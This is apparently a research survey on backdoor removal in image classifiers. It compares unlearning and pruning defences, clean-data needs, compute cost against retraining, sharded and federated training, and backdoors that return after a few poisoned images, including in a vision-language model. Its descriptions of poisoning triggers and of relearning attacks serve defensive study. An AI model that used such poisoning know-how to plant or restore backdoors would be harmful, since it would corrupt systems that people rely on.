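In a University of Cambridge master's thesis, *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, Aramandla (2024) compared nine methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% or 10% of the images poisoned. Two of the four triggers were patterns blended over the whole image at 20% opacity, one of them a checkerboard. The third was an 8 × 8 patch at the same opacity, and the fourth altered some of the image's frequencies in a way the eye can't see.

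Five methods used 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 clean images. For four of these methods, the table gives attack success and then clean accuracy, each averaged over the four triggers. CF-k fine-tunes only the last layers.

| Method | Poisoning rate | 100 images | 500 images | 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 74.7% / 85.4% | 52.2% / 82.8% | 39.3% / 83.6% |
| CF-k | 1% | 43.7% / 85.4% | 35.6% / 85.1% | 11.6% / 85.7% |
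| NAD | 1% | 7.3% / 67.3% | 10.9% / 76.1% | 11.6% / 79.5% |
| ANP | 1% | 60.3% / 69.2% | 50.7% / 74.5% | 27.5% / 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 68.4% / 81.3% | 71.5% / 84.1% | 20.6% / 82.5% |
| CF-k | 10% | 77.3% / 72.9% | 72.3% / 82.7% | 31.7% / 83.7% |
| NAD | 10% | 23.0% / 68.1% | 23.8% / 78.8% | 9.1% / 85.3% |
| ANP | 10% | 13.6% / 77.8% | 11.4% / 83.1% | 6.6% / 88.2% |

Before any repair, clean accuracy averaged about 90% and attack success about 99%. The results only partly support Aramandla's conclusion that NAD and ANP are effective with few clean samples. With 100 images, NAD removed most of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. With few images, ANP worked well only at the 10% poisoning rate. At 1%, the frequency trigger still succeeded at least 59.7% of the time after ANP, whatever the size of the clean set.

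A higher poisoning rate may help ANP by leaving a clearer trace of the backdoor in the network. Wu and colleagues found that, for the same wave-shaped trigger, ANP pruned 328 neurons from a model with 5% poisoning and 466 from one with 10%.

The best method also depends on the size of the clean set. With 3,000 clean images at 1% poisoning, CF-k matched NAD's attack success rate and kept six points more clean accuracy. With 100 images, NAD was the only one of the four methods that came close to removing the backdoors.

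The fifth method, I-BAU, was unstable. In 12 of its 40 runs the gradients grew without limit and destroyed the model, which the thesis records as 0% accuracy and 100% attack success. Two more runs left accuracy at 11% and 26%, and 17 others left attack success at 45% or higher. The remaining nine runs worked, eight of them against the patch backdoor. At 10% poisoning, I-BAU removed the patch backdoor with 100 images, leaving attack success at 3.9% and clean accuracy at 86.7%.

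Aramandla blames the failed runs on I-BAU's sensitivity to its settings, and didn't tune most of those runs further. Wu and colleagues found that varying one of its settings made little difference against BadNets and Blended. Aramandla's thesis used newly written code, so some of the instability could come from the implementation.

### Four methods given impure forget sets

The other four methods received a forget set with the same number of images as had been poisoned. The thesis sets an "identification rate", the share of this set that is actually poisoned. At a rate of 80% with 10% poisoning, the forget set has 4,000 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones, and the other 1,000 poisoned images stay in the rest of the data. Lowering the rate leaves more poisoned images out of the forget set and puts more clean ones in. Goel and colleagues changed only how many poisoned images were left out,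 so their results aren't directly comparable.

One of the four methods, Poisoned Sample Sensitivity (PSS), alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest. The table shows attack success averaged over the four triggers.

| Method | Poisoning rate | Rate 100% | Rate 80% | Rate 50% | Rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | 1% | 11.7% | 50.6% | 82.5% | 91.3% |
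| PSS | 1% | 21.0% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| ABL | 1% | 5.4% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 92.9% |
| SSD | 1% | 10.1% | 32.0% | 46.5% | 47.4% |
| Remove and retrain | 10% | 6.8% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 97.2% |
| PSS | 10% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| ABL | 10% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 51.0% |
| SSD | 10% | 8.9% | 13.2% | 54.1% | 55.3% |

According to the abstract, ABL can perform well "even with small, inaccurate unlearning sample sets". At 10% poisoning, this holds for inaccurate sets as long as they are at least 50% accurate. When the sets were only 20% accurate, ABL still worked on the two blended triggers, but attack success stayed at 96% or more for the patch and frequency triggers. At 1% poisoning, where the sets were small, reducing their accuracy from 100% to 80% was enough to leave attack success between 36% and 91%.

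ABL and PSS both use gradient ascent, but in the thesis ABL fine-tunes on the rest of the data before the ascent begins, while PSS trains on it after every pass. PSS therefore keeps relearning the backdoor from the undiscovered poison in that data, which probably explains its collapse at 80%.

ABL may do poorly at 1% poisoning partly because it hasn't run for enough passes. The forget set is a tenth of its size at 10% poisoning, so each pass makes a tenth as many ascent steps at the same batch size. For one blended trigger at 1% poisoning, Aramandla found that ABL with a less accurate forget set eventually reached a similar attack success rate, but took more passes. Extra passes can also severely reduce clean accuracy. At 10% poisoning and a rate of 80%, ABL reduced the attack success rate of one blended trigger to 0.4% but left clean accuracy at 53.8%.

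SSD worked best with impure forget sets when 1% of the training data was poisoned. With a forget set that was 20% poisoned, it cut attack success for the two blended triggers to 7.8% and 4.8% and hardly changed clean accuracy. The importance ratio from the earlier section, q · |D| / |P|, helps explain this. For the same forget set, a weight that responds only to the trigger has a ratio of 20 at 1% training-data poisoning but only 2 at 10%, so SSD can distinguish it from ordinary weights more easily at the lower rate. Three of the four triggers fit this pattern when the forget set was 50% or 20% poisoned. The patch trigger showed the opposite pattern, with attack success of 99.6% at 1% training-data poisoning and 4.1% at 10%.

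These are best-case results for SSD, because Aramandla had to tune its settings separately for each configuration. Several of the other methods could stop once attack success was low, but a defender can't measure attack success without the trigger. The thesis also gives a single figure for each case, with no spread over random seeds. Its retrained models are a poor reference too. Even with all the poison removed, they were 4 to 9 points less accurate than the backdoored models, probably because they had far less training.

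Unlearning a forget set that contains no poisoned data harms the model without any benefit. Wu and colleagues tested how well ABL finds poisoned data when an attack adds triggers only to images of the target class. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when 10% of the data was poisoned, but none were when 5% was. *Trap and Replace* (2022) also found that ABL considerably lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

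### Sixteen methods with 2 to 100 images per class

Wu and colleagues compared many more methods than the thesis, but gave their fine-tuning defences a fixed 5% of the training data, which is 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 and only 25 on Tiny ImageNet. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, and the smaller number of images per class may be part of the reason. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) argues that percentages make datasets hard to compare, and that even 1% of a large dataset may be more than a defender can get.

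Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, set the number of clean images per class at 2, 10 or 100, which on CIFAR-10 means 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total. They tested 16 methods on eight attacks, three datasets, four kinds of network and three poisoning rates, and repeated each test with ten different draws of clean images. They ran 122,236 experiments, mostly with code from *BackdoorBench*.

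Pruning lost less accuracy than fine-tuning as the clean set shrank. ANP and BNP kept about the same clean accuracy and corrected accuracy, though ANP's median attack success rose. BNP looks for neurons whose typical outputs on clean images differ from those recorded in training. FT-SAM, NAD and PBE (which trains on deliberately disturbed images) lost much more clean accuracy and restored fewer true labels. SAU, which trains the model against disturbances that fool both the current model and the original one, was less affected.

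Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. With 20 images, a fine-tuned model can fit those images almost perfectly and get worse on others, while pruning sets far fewer values.

Across all amounts of data, SAU and FT-SAM removed backdoors most reliably, though they lowered clean accuracy somewhat. None of the newer pruning methods beat the median results of Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018. Adversarial Weight Masking, designed to improve on ANP when clean data is scarce, did worse than ANP overall. I-BAU did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on attack success, clean accuracy and corrected accuracy. That comparison used the benchmark's code, so the thesis's new implementation can't be the only reason for I-BAU's poor results.

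The studies' findings differ on how much the poisoning rate matters. Dunnett and colleagues found that it made little difference to most methods, although FT-SAM removed less of the backdoor at low rates. In the thesis, the rate often determined whether a method worked. Dunnett and colleagues pooled results over many attacks and networks, so gains in some cases may have cancelled losses in others.

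More clean data can hurt some methods. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that its own method did about equally well with every size of clean set, while a competing method, MCL, lost clean accuracy when given 20% or more of the data. Researchers have an interest in their own method doing well, so this comparison carries less weight than an independent benchmark.

### What each family of methods needs

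Wu and colleagues also list the inputs each defence takes. The table below combines these with the amounts of data that worked in published tests, mostly on CIFAR-10. The amounts are rough guides, since a harder trigger or a different network can raise them. "Recorded labels" are the training set's labels, including the attacker's false ones. BCU, in the second-last row, trains a partly reset copy of the model to match the old model's outputs.

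| Family | Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Labels | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the found poison | nearly all | no separate set | recorded | all |
| Ascent plus training on the rest (NegGrad+, SCRUB, PSS) | nearly all | no separate set | recorded | all or a sample |
| Weight dampening (SSD, Potion) | about a tenth for a patch | none | recorded | once, to estimate importance |
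| Isolating poison during training (ABL) | none known beforehand | none | recorded | all, with control of training |
| Subtracting a learned trigger (TBAR) | 2,000 images with the trigger, or a recovered trigger | a small validation set | target label, plus true labels for validation | none |
| Trigger recovery (Neural Cleanse, BaEraser, I-BAU) | none | about 2,500, or 100 for I-BAU on easy triggers | true | none |
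| Fine-tuning and attention distillation (FT-SAM, NAD) | none | about 2,500 | true | none |
| Pruning and resetting neurons (ANP, ULRL) | none | 50 to 1,000 | true | none |
| Output distillation (BCU) | none | some, from any source | none | none |
| Weights only (CLP) | none | none | none | none |

BNP is an exception among the pruning methods, because it needs clean images but no labels.

### Poison in the clean set

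A few poisoned images in the clean set can stop a repair from working. *GARD* (2026) defends a CLIP model with 20,000 clean ImageNet images, 20 for each class. The test added images with the trigger and the attacker's target label to this set. Attack success after the defence was 0.82% with no poisoned images, 19.03% with one and 68.68% with two. With 20 or more, the defence had almost no effect.

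One poisoned image is only 0.005% of the whole set, but the target class had just 20 clean images. Clean accuracy stayed at 60% to 61% with one or two poisoned images, so measuring it would not reveal the poisoning.

Other defences may tolerate more poison, but researchers seldom test this. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that many defences assume that a clean set is available. It found that a single poisoned sample made one detector of poisoned images worse than guessing. That result concerns detection, so it doesn't show how much poison a removal method can tolerate.

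A random sample of the training data is unlikely to be clean enough. With 1% poisoning, the chance that n random images include no poison is:

0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the available images are poisoned, the chance that a random sample contains no poisoned images is 37% for 100 images and 0.7% for 500. Inspection reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If an inspector checks every image and misses one poisoned image in 20, on average 0.25 poisoned images would remain in a set of 500 and 1.25 in a set of 2,500. The chance that at least one remains is then about 22% for the smaller set and 71% for the larger. A method that needs fewer clean images is therefore more likely to get a set with no poisoned ones.

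### Images from elsewhere and missing classes

A defender could avoid the attacker's data by taking new photographs or using another dataset. These images may differ from the training data in lighting, framing or subject, which affects some methods differently from others. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that stay inactive on the defender's images, so a set without night scenes could lead it to remove neurons that recognise objects in the dark.

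BNP prunes neurons whose outputs on the clean images differ from those recorded during training by much more than the average for their layer. A difference between the clean images and the training data would do little harm if it affected all neurons about equally, but if it affected only some, BNP could mistake ordinary neurons for backdoor neurons.

Fine-tuning data that lacks a whole class causes a related problem. Fine-tuning on images of every class except aeroplanes only lowers the model's aeroplane score. If "aeroplane" is also the target label, attack success would fall because the model had stopped predicting that label for any image. A validation set drawn from the same images would contain no aeroplanes, so it would not show the damage.

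A random sample of a given size is more likely to miss some classes when the dataset has many. With 500 random images from Tiny ImageNet's 200 equally sized classes, each class has an 8% chance of being absent, so about 16 would be missing on average. The benchmarks that fix the number of images per class include every class, so they don't measure the effect of missing ones. *AEVA* (2021) varied how many of the 200 classes supplied clean images, but it tested a method that only detects backdoors.

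### Unlabelled, sifted and synthetic data

BCU needs no labels because it trains a copy of the old model to match the old model's outputs. Before training, it resets some of the copy's weights, with a larger share in the deeper layers. As with ULRL in the toy classifier, the reset can erase the patch weight, and training on images without the patch doesn't restore it. According to Dunnett and colleagues, BCU can use any images of the right size, labelled or not, even from another distribution. They didn't test BCU, because a fair test would have needed several outside datasets.

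The images don't need labels, but they still have to be checked to make sure none contain the trigger. If an image of a horse with the trigger patch gets in, the old model classifies it as "aeroplane" and the copy learns the backdoor from that output.

Defenders can also sift a usable set from the poisoned training data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to separate samples that look clean from suspicious ones. Defences given a verified clean set equal to 5% of the training data succeeded in 23 cases. They succeeded in 25 cases with data sifted from a tenth of the poisoned training set, and in 35 with data sifted from all of it. The sifted sets came from more data than the verified one, so the result suggests that having more data can make up for some uncertainty about whether it is clean. Sifting requires access to the training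 data, which someone who has only downloaded the model doesn't have.

Synthetic images would be easy to produce and could be made without the attacker's trigger. BCU's requirements would in principle allow them, but neither the thesis nor the two large benchmarks tested generated images as a clean set. Unrealistic generated images would cause the same problems as photographs from another distribution.

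### The cost of getting and checking clean data

At five seconds per image, one person would need about three and a half hours to inspect 2,500 images and about 69 hours to inspect all 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A second inspector who also missed one poisoned image in 20, independently of the first, would cut the chance that a poisoned image remains in the set of 2,500 from 71% to about 6%. But two people looking for wrong labels would both miss a faint trigger on a correctly labelled image.

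Spot checks are too weak for a method as sensitive as *GARD*. Finding no poison in 300 random images from a large set shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 1% of the set is poisoned. Images from a source that the attacker couldn't reach are safer, but most methods need them labelled, which can require an expert, as with medical scans.

The defender needs further clean images to choose settings and check the result. Wu and colleagues found that the pruning threshold strongly affected attack success and clean accuracy for ANP and CLP. Even a defender using CLP therefore needs labelled images to measure how much a threshold reduces accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues note that holding back images leaves fewer for the repair, and that the defender can't measure attack success with them.

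In the pruning study that criticised percentages, methods that need validation data hold back 10% of the clean set. With two images per class on CIFAR-10, that is two of the 20 images, so measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) gives its defences ten images, one per class, so holding back even one would leave the repair with no images of that class.

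The standard error of an accuracy p measured on v images is:

√(p(1 − p) / v)

A measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 4.2 points with 50 test images and 0.9 points with 1,000. Testing the original and repaired models on the same images reduces the noise in the comparison, but with 50 images each one still counts for two points. A defender who wants to limit the accuracy loss to two points may therefore need more images for checking than for the repair. Checking each class separately takes even more, because with ten images per class a single mistake changes that class's accuracy by ten points.

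Choosing among repaired models may need less data. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses clean text to guide this choice. On a two-class task, the method still selected candidates with low attack success when the clean set was reduced from 100 samples to 40.

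## Running time compared with retraining from scratch

Inspecting data can take people hours, but published running times for unlearning usually cover only the computer's work, and often only one part of it. To know whether unlearning saves time, a defender has to count the whole job:

speed-up = T_retrain / (T_detect + T_search + T_unlearn + T_check)

The speed-up is the time to retrain from scratch (T_retrain) divided by the total time unlearning takes. That total is the time to find the poisoned samples or prepare a clean set, try out settings, run the method with the chosen settings (T_unlearn) and test the result. Unlearning is faster than retraining only if the speed-up is above 1. A paper that counts only T_unlearn overstates the speed-up.

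Retraining usually needs no search for settings, because the owner already has ones that worked. It still needs detection, so if both methods use the same forget set, T_detect should be included in both running times. Detection time can matter more than computing time when one method needs fewer of the poisoned images. At five seconds per image, a person would take about 14 hours to find 100 of the 500 patched images in CIFAR-10 and 69 hours to find them all. If Potion can work with 100 and retraining needs all 500, Potion saves 55 hours of inspection and about two minutes of computing.

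### How a search for settings uses up the saving

In 2024, Schoepf and Foster timed their methods on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, using the small ResNet-9 network and CIFAR-10 with 500 patched images. They measured the first three times below, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Procedure | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 141.10 s | 1 |
| SSD, one setting | 4.42 s | 31.9 |
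| Potion, full search | 11.29 s | 12.5 |
| SSD, 50 settings, each run from the start | about 221 s | 0.6 |
| SSD, 50 settings, importances computed once | about 14 s | about 10 |

Goel and colleagues tried 50 settings for each SSD result. A defender who repeated the whole run for each setting would need longer than retraining takes, even though a paper that timed only one run could report a speed-up of 32.

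Most of this work is unnecessary because the estimates of how much each weight matters, which take more than four of the 4.42 seconds, don't depend on the settings. A defender can compute them once, then spend about 0.2 seconds per setting on changing the weights and testing the forget set. The true total would be slightly above 14 seconds, because Goel and colleagues' selection rule also requires measuring accuracy on a validation set.

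Potion reuses its estimates in this way, and its search took more than 30 steps on average. When Schoepf and Foster cut the step size from 10% to 1%, the search took more than five times as long, reducing the speed-up to less than 2.5. Doubling the search value at each step should need only about five steps, or roughly five seconds. In the main tests, doubling also healed slightly more of the poison (95.64% against 93.72%) but lowered clean accuracy slightly more (by 1.83 points against 1.41). A defender with several processors could instead test all the steps at once.

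The speed-up depends mainly on how many passes over the training data a method avoids. Schoepf and Foster give the training length as 4,000 epochs, which can't fit into 141 seconds. The figure is probably the number of weight updates, which would match the roughly 41 passes in Goel and colleagues' tests. If so, each pass takes about 3.4 seconds, and estimating the importances takes little longer than one pass. A method that uses a tenth of the original training computation, the limit Pawelczyk and colleagues set, is 10 times as fast as retraining if it is run once, but no faster if it needs ten trial runs.

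### Timings that leave out part of the work

Some published times cover only part of a run. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports 18.25 seconds for its method TRW-2R, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and four A40 graphics cards. This is the time for one epoch, and the method needs up to ten, so a full run can take about three minutes, or 12 minutes of processor time across the four cards.

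Preparation time is also easy to leave out of the comparison. Chen, Wang and Huang (2021) report in *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* that their method, which they tested partly on backdoors, is 15 times faster than retraining. The method first trains a reference model on part of the retain set, then adjusts the old model until both give similar outputs on the forget set. If the reference model trains for as many passes as the original did, a total speed-up of 15 is possible only when it uses less than about 7% of the data. With a fifth of the data, the speed-up can't exceed 5, however quick the adjustment is.

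The speed ranking of methods can change with the task. *ADE* (2026) compares eight methods on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. On the backdoor tasks, run on an RTX 5070 Ti laptop card, the paper's own method took 0.98 seconds, gradient ascent 1.47, fine-tuning 17.82 and SSD 31.76. SSD was the slowest of the eight on these tasks, although it avoids further training. These times are for single runs and exclude loading data from disk, which could add noticeably to a job that takes one second.

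ADE's speed advantage over SSD also shrank on larger tasks. On tasks with 100,000 recorded transitions to process, ADE took 7.06 seconds and SSD took 34.99, so ADE was five times as fast instead of 32 times. SSD's time hardly changed between the two kinds of task.

### Repairs that use clean data

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared the running times of defences given clean images equal to 5% of CIFAR-10. Pruning methods were usually the fastest. CLP, which needs only the model's weights, took about two seconds. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, which both recover the trigger, took the longest. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once for each label, so a dataset with 200 labels needs 20 times as many searches as CIFAR-10, which has 10.

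CLP was fast but repaired the model poorly. Over eight attacks on a ResNet-18, it left attack success at 55.1% on average and reduced clean accuracy from 89.9% to 70.4%. BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues' own method, took 418 seconds on that network. It reduced average attack success to 4.8% when given the target label and 1.4% without it, with clean accuracy of about 85.6% either way. I-BAU and SAU were somewhat faster than BI-BAU but left attack success at 33.8% and 10.0%, respectively.

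BI-BAU took 418 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for 20 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. These figures don't show a speed-up over retraining, because neither measures retraining time. Schoepf and Foster retrained their smaller network from scratch in a third of BI-BAU's time. The set-ups differ, but the two times suggest that thoroughly repairing a small image classifier may save no computing time. A defender with only 2,500 clean images can't retrain from scratch anyway, because retraining requires the rest of the training data.

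### What happens with larger models

A larger network slows every pass over the data, for retraining and unlearning alike, so the speed-up may not change much. For methods like Potion, however, searching for settings takes a smaller share of the time. With WideResNet-28x10, the larger network that Schoepf and Foster used for CIFAR-100, estimating the importances took more than 65 seconds. Each search step took about one second, or about 1/65 as long, compared with about 1/20 for the ResNet-9. Trying 50 SSD settings on the larger network would take about two minutes if the importances were estimated once and reused, and about 55 minutes if they were estimated again for each setting.

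BI-BAU took 36% longer than ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and 64% longer (947 seconds compared with 578) on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with several times as many weights. Network size may not be the only reason for the larger increase, because Zhu and colleagues also used smaller batches for the transformer.

Many large image models start from public weights, so retraining them can be quick. Zhu and colleagues created their backdoored transformer by training CLIP's public weights for ten epochs on poisoned CIFAR-10. An owner who trusts the public weights and has found all the poisoned data can start from those weights again and repeat only the ten epochs, without the poison. Schoepf and Foster trained their transformer for two epochs on ImageNet. If re-estimating the importances takes about as long as one epoch of training, Potion could be at most about twice as fast as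 repeating that training.

For a given speed-up, the time saved grows with the length of the original training. At a speed-up of 12.5, a defender saves about two minutes on the ResNet-9. If training took a week, unlearning at the same speed-up would take about 13 hours.

### SISA and poison in many shards

An owner can also prepare for unlearning when first training the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The owner divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a model on each one. All the models then vote on how to classify an image. If the owner has to remove a training image, only the model whose shard contains it needs retraining. With 20 shards of equal size, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data.

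Slicing adds a smaller saving within each shard. The owner divides a shard into R slices, trains on the first, saves the weights, adds the second slice, trains again and so on. Removing an image from the seventh slice means going back to the weights saved after the sixth. On average, this leaves the following share of the shard's retraining:

2/3 + 1/(3R)

The result is 0.7 for ten slices and never falls below two-thirds, so slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average.

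For privacy requests, a few people may ask for deletion at a time. A backdoor usually involves many samples, and one poisoned image is enough to make its whole shard need retraining. Suppose the defender has found K poisoned images scattered at random among N training images. The chance that a particular shard contains none of them is about (1 − 1/S)ᴷ, so the expected number of images in the retraining is:

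N·[1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ] − K

The table applies this formula to CIFAR-10 with 20 shards and no slicing.

| Poisoned images found | Shards to retrain, on average | Images to retrain on, on average | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,499 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 11,306 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 20,053 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 47,636 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 20.0 | 49,500 | 1.00 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time saving disappears after more than about three deletions per shard. Slicing doesn't help either, because the owner has to restart training from the earliest affected slice, which is almost always the first when a shard has many poisoned images.

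Using more shards would leave more of them untouched, but each model would then learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five points with more than 20 shards, even on simple tasks such as recognising house numbers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by an average of 18.76 points from 76.15%. Starting each shard's model from weights trained on other data reduced the loss. With ten shards of CIFAR-100 and a network pretrained on ImageNet, the loss was about four points.

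Sharded training also needs more storage and more computation for each prediction. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, or about 44 MB at four bytes each. Twenty shards with ten slices each require 200 saved copies, or 8.8 GB. Each new image must go through 20 networks instead of one.

SISA needs less retraining if the owner can guess which samples will need to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the expected retraining by putting data with a similar chance of deletion in the same shards, but in their example with 19 shards, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. An owner worried about backdoors could keep each supplier's data together. If one supplier was the attacker, only that supplier's shards would need retraining, and until then the backdoor would affect only a few of the votes. An attacker who supplied data under many names would defeat this arrangement.

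*TrustErase* (2026) does even more of the work in advance by training the model for a list of possible forget sets, so that removing any of them later is instant. In a CIFAR-10 test on an H100 processor, with each of the ten classes as a possible forget set, this training took 62.53 minutes. Competing methods took 18.9 minutes on average to unlearn one class. The paper reports that TrustErase took about 32 minutes longer than their training and unlearning combined, which implies that ordinary training took about 12 minutes. If so, unlearning one class with the competing methods took longer, on average, than retraining.

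TrustErase can require up to a day of extra training for a forget set that isn't on its list. Someone defending against a backdoor could list whole suppliers in advance, but not 500 unknown images.

### Removing one participant in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, they train the current model on their own data and send the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them. An attacker can take part and send changes that plant a backdoor.

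If the server has stored every participant's changes, it can subtract the attacker's:

θ_new = θ_final − Σ w·Δᵣ

Here Δᵣ is the attacker's change in round r and w is its share of the average. The subtraction takes very little time because it involves no training, but it doesn't produce the same model as retraining. After the first round, the honest participants trained a model that already contained the attacker's changes, so their own changes would have been different without the attacker. The subtraction can therefore damage the model, and the server has to repair it with further training. That repair takes up most of the running time and is part of T_unlearn.

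Chen and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the server uses stored changes to shorten the retraining of the remaining participants. They object that the stored changes contain information about the data to be forgotten and take a lot of storage. If 100 participants each send changes to a ResNet-18 in 100 rounds, the server has to keep about 440 GB.

In some federated systems, participants exchange models directly instead of through a server. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) tests a method called RR-DU in this setting, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After about 100 rounds of training, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. RR-DU brought this down to about 10%, the same as retraining, while fine-tuning left it at about 18% on MNIST. The results show progress by training round, not in seconds, so they don't establish a speed-up.

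### Poison that makes unlearning slower

An attacker can also target the running time. For simple models such as logistic regression, some unlearning methods certify that their result is statistically close to a retrained model. These methods make a fast approximate update for each deletion and track an upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound is too high for the certificate to hold, they retrain from scratch. The speed-up therefore depends on how many deletions they can handle before retraining.

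*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) showed that poisoned training data can make these methods retrain much more often. On four datasets, the number of fast updates between retrainings fell by 67% to 94%. In a test with two handwritten digits, it fell from 132 to about 8. The model's accuracy stayed the same, so the owner would not have detected the poisoning by testing accuracy.

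The effect on cost is large because a fast update takes about a thousandth of the time of retraining. With n fast updates before each retraining, the average speed-up per deletion is:

(n + 1) / (1 + n/1000)

This gives about 117 for ordinary data and 9 for the poisoned data. With some model settings, the first deletion forced retraining, so there was no speed-up.

These tests involved only logistic regression, and the poison was designed to slow down deletion, not to plant a trigger. Marchant and colleagues note that methods with a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down in this way but may remove such data incompletely. Most of the approximate methods for deep networks have a fixed number of steps or a limit set by the defender, so poison that is hard to remove is more likely to leave part of the backdoor in place than to lengthen a single run.

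### When retraining is the wrong comparison

A privacy researcher can treat retraining time as a strict upper limit for unlearning, because retraining without the forget set gives the right answer, so a slower method has no purpose. Schoepf and Foster point out that this limit doesn't apply when some of the poisoned data hasn't been found. When a fifth of the patched images have been found, retraining takes 141 seconds and leaves the backdoor working. Even the wasteful 221-second SSD search would then be a better use of the defender's time, as long as the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

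The realistic alternative in that case is to find the remaining poisoned images and then retrain. Inspecting the other 40,000 CIFAR-10 images would take another 55 hours, so a successful repair could take a whole day and still be faster. Someone who has only downloaded the model can't inspect the training data or retrain on it, and a new model trained on a few clean images would probably be much less accurate.

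Unlearning's speed matters most when the owner has the training data and has found all the poisoned examples, because retraining would then certainly remove the backdoor. For a small image classifier that retrains in a few minutes, saving that time is hardly worth the risk of an incomplete repair.

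## Backdoors that return after apparent removal

When the attack success rate is near zero, the original trigger no longer changes the model's answers, but the model may still retain some of what it learned from the poison. Suppose training raised the toy classifier's patch weight c to 4, and the classifier labels a patched horse "aeroplane" whenever c is above 2. A repair that lowers c to 1.9 reduces attack success to zero but leaves almost half of the association, and a little further training could push c back above 2.

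A deep network can also stop responding to the original trigger but keep the rest of the backdoor. For example, early layers might detect the white patch, and a later layer might map that signal to the label "aeroplane". If a repair removes only the patch detector, another pattern that produces the same internal signal will still set off the backdoor.

Two studies from 2024 looked for remnants of backdoors after apparent removal. The first measured how quickly repaired models relearn a backdoor, and the second searched for altered triggers that still work. Both also tested models that had never had a backdoor, and this comparison supports the first study's claims much better than the second's.

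### Relearning from a few poisoned images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with five published defences. They then trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, all clean except for a few that carried the original trigger and the target label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack that poisons only images already in the target class.

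They ran the same test on a clean model and on a model repaired with the attacker's real trigger. For that repair, they stamped the trigger on a tenth of the defender's clean images, kept the true labels and trained for 20 epochs. The table shows attack success for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned, averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning | Range after relearning |
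|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% to 8.1% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% to 100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% to 100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5% to 100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6% to 100% |

Before relearning, Feature Shift Tuning had the same attack success rate as the clean model, so the usual test could not distinguish the two. Relearning also lowered average clean accuracy by less than a point for every defence, so an owner who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the backdoor had returned.

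The backdoor didn't come back in every case. With 1% poisoning, the Blended attack's success rate reached only 0.8% on the model repaired with ANP, less than the 2.8% on the clean model. On a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, attack success rose to only 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for LC. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the researchers used 10 to 35 poisoned images, attack success ended between 38% and 100% for the three defences they tested, compared with less than 3% for the clean models.

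Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images small because ten BadNets images would also have raised attack success considerably in a clean model. This limits the practical danger, since an attacker who can add five images to a later round of training can probably add ten, and then doesn't need a leftover backdoor. The result is more useful for showing that the repaired models still differ from a clean one in a way that attack success alone doesn't reveal.

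Later studies found the same weakness in other defences and larger models. Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, repeated the test in 2026 on BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, and attack success rose above 80% in most cases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, slowed the backdoor's return, but the comparison didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining rise came from learning the backdoor anew.

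### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain why the real trigger gave a more lasting repair, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, θ₀, with those of the repaired model, θ₁:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁

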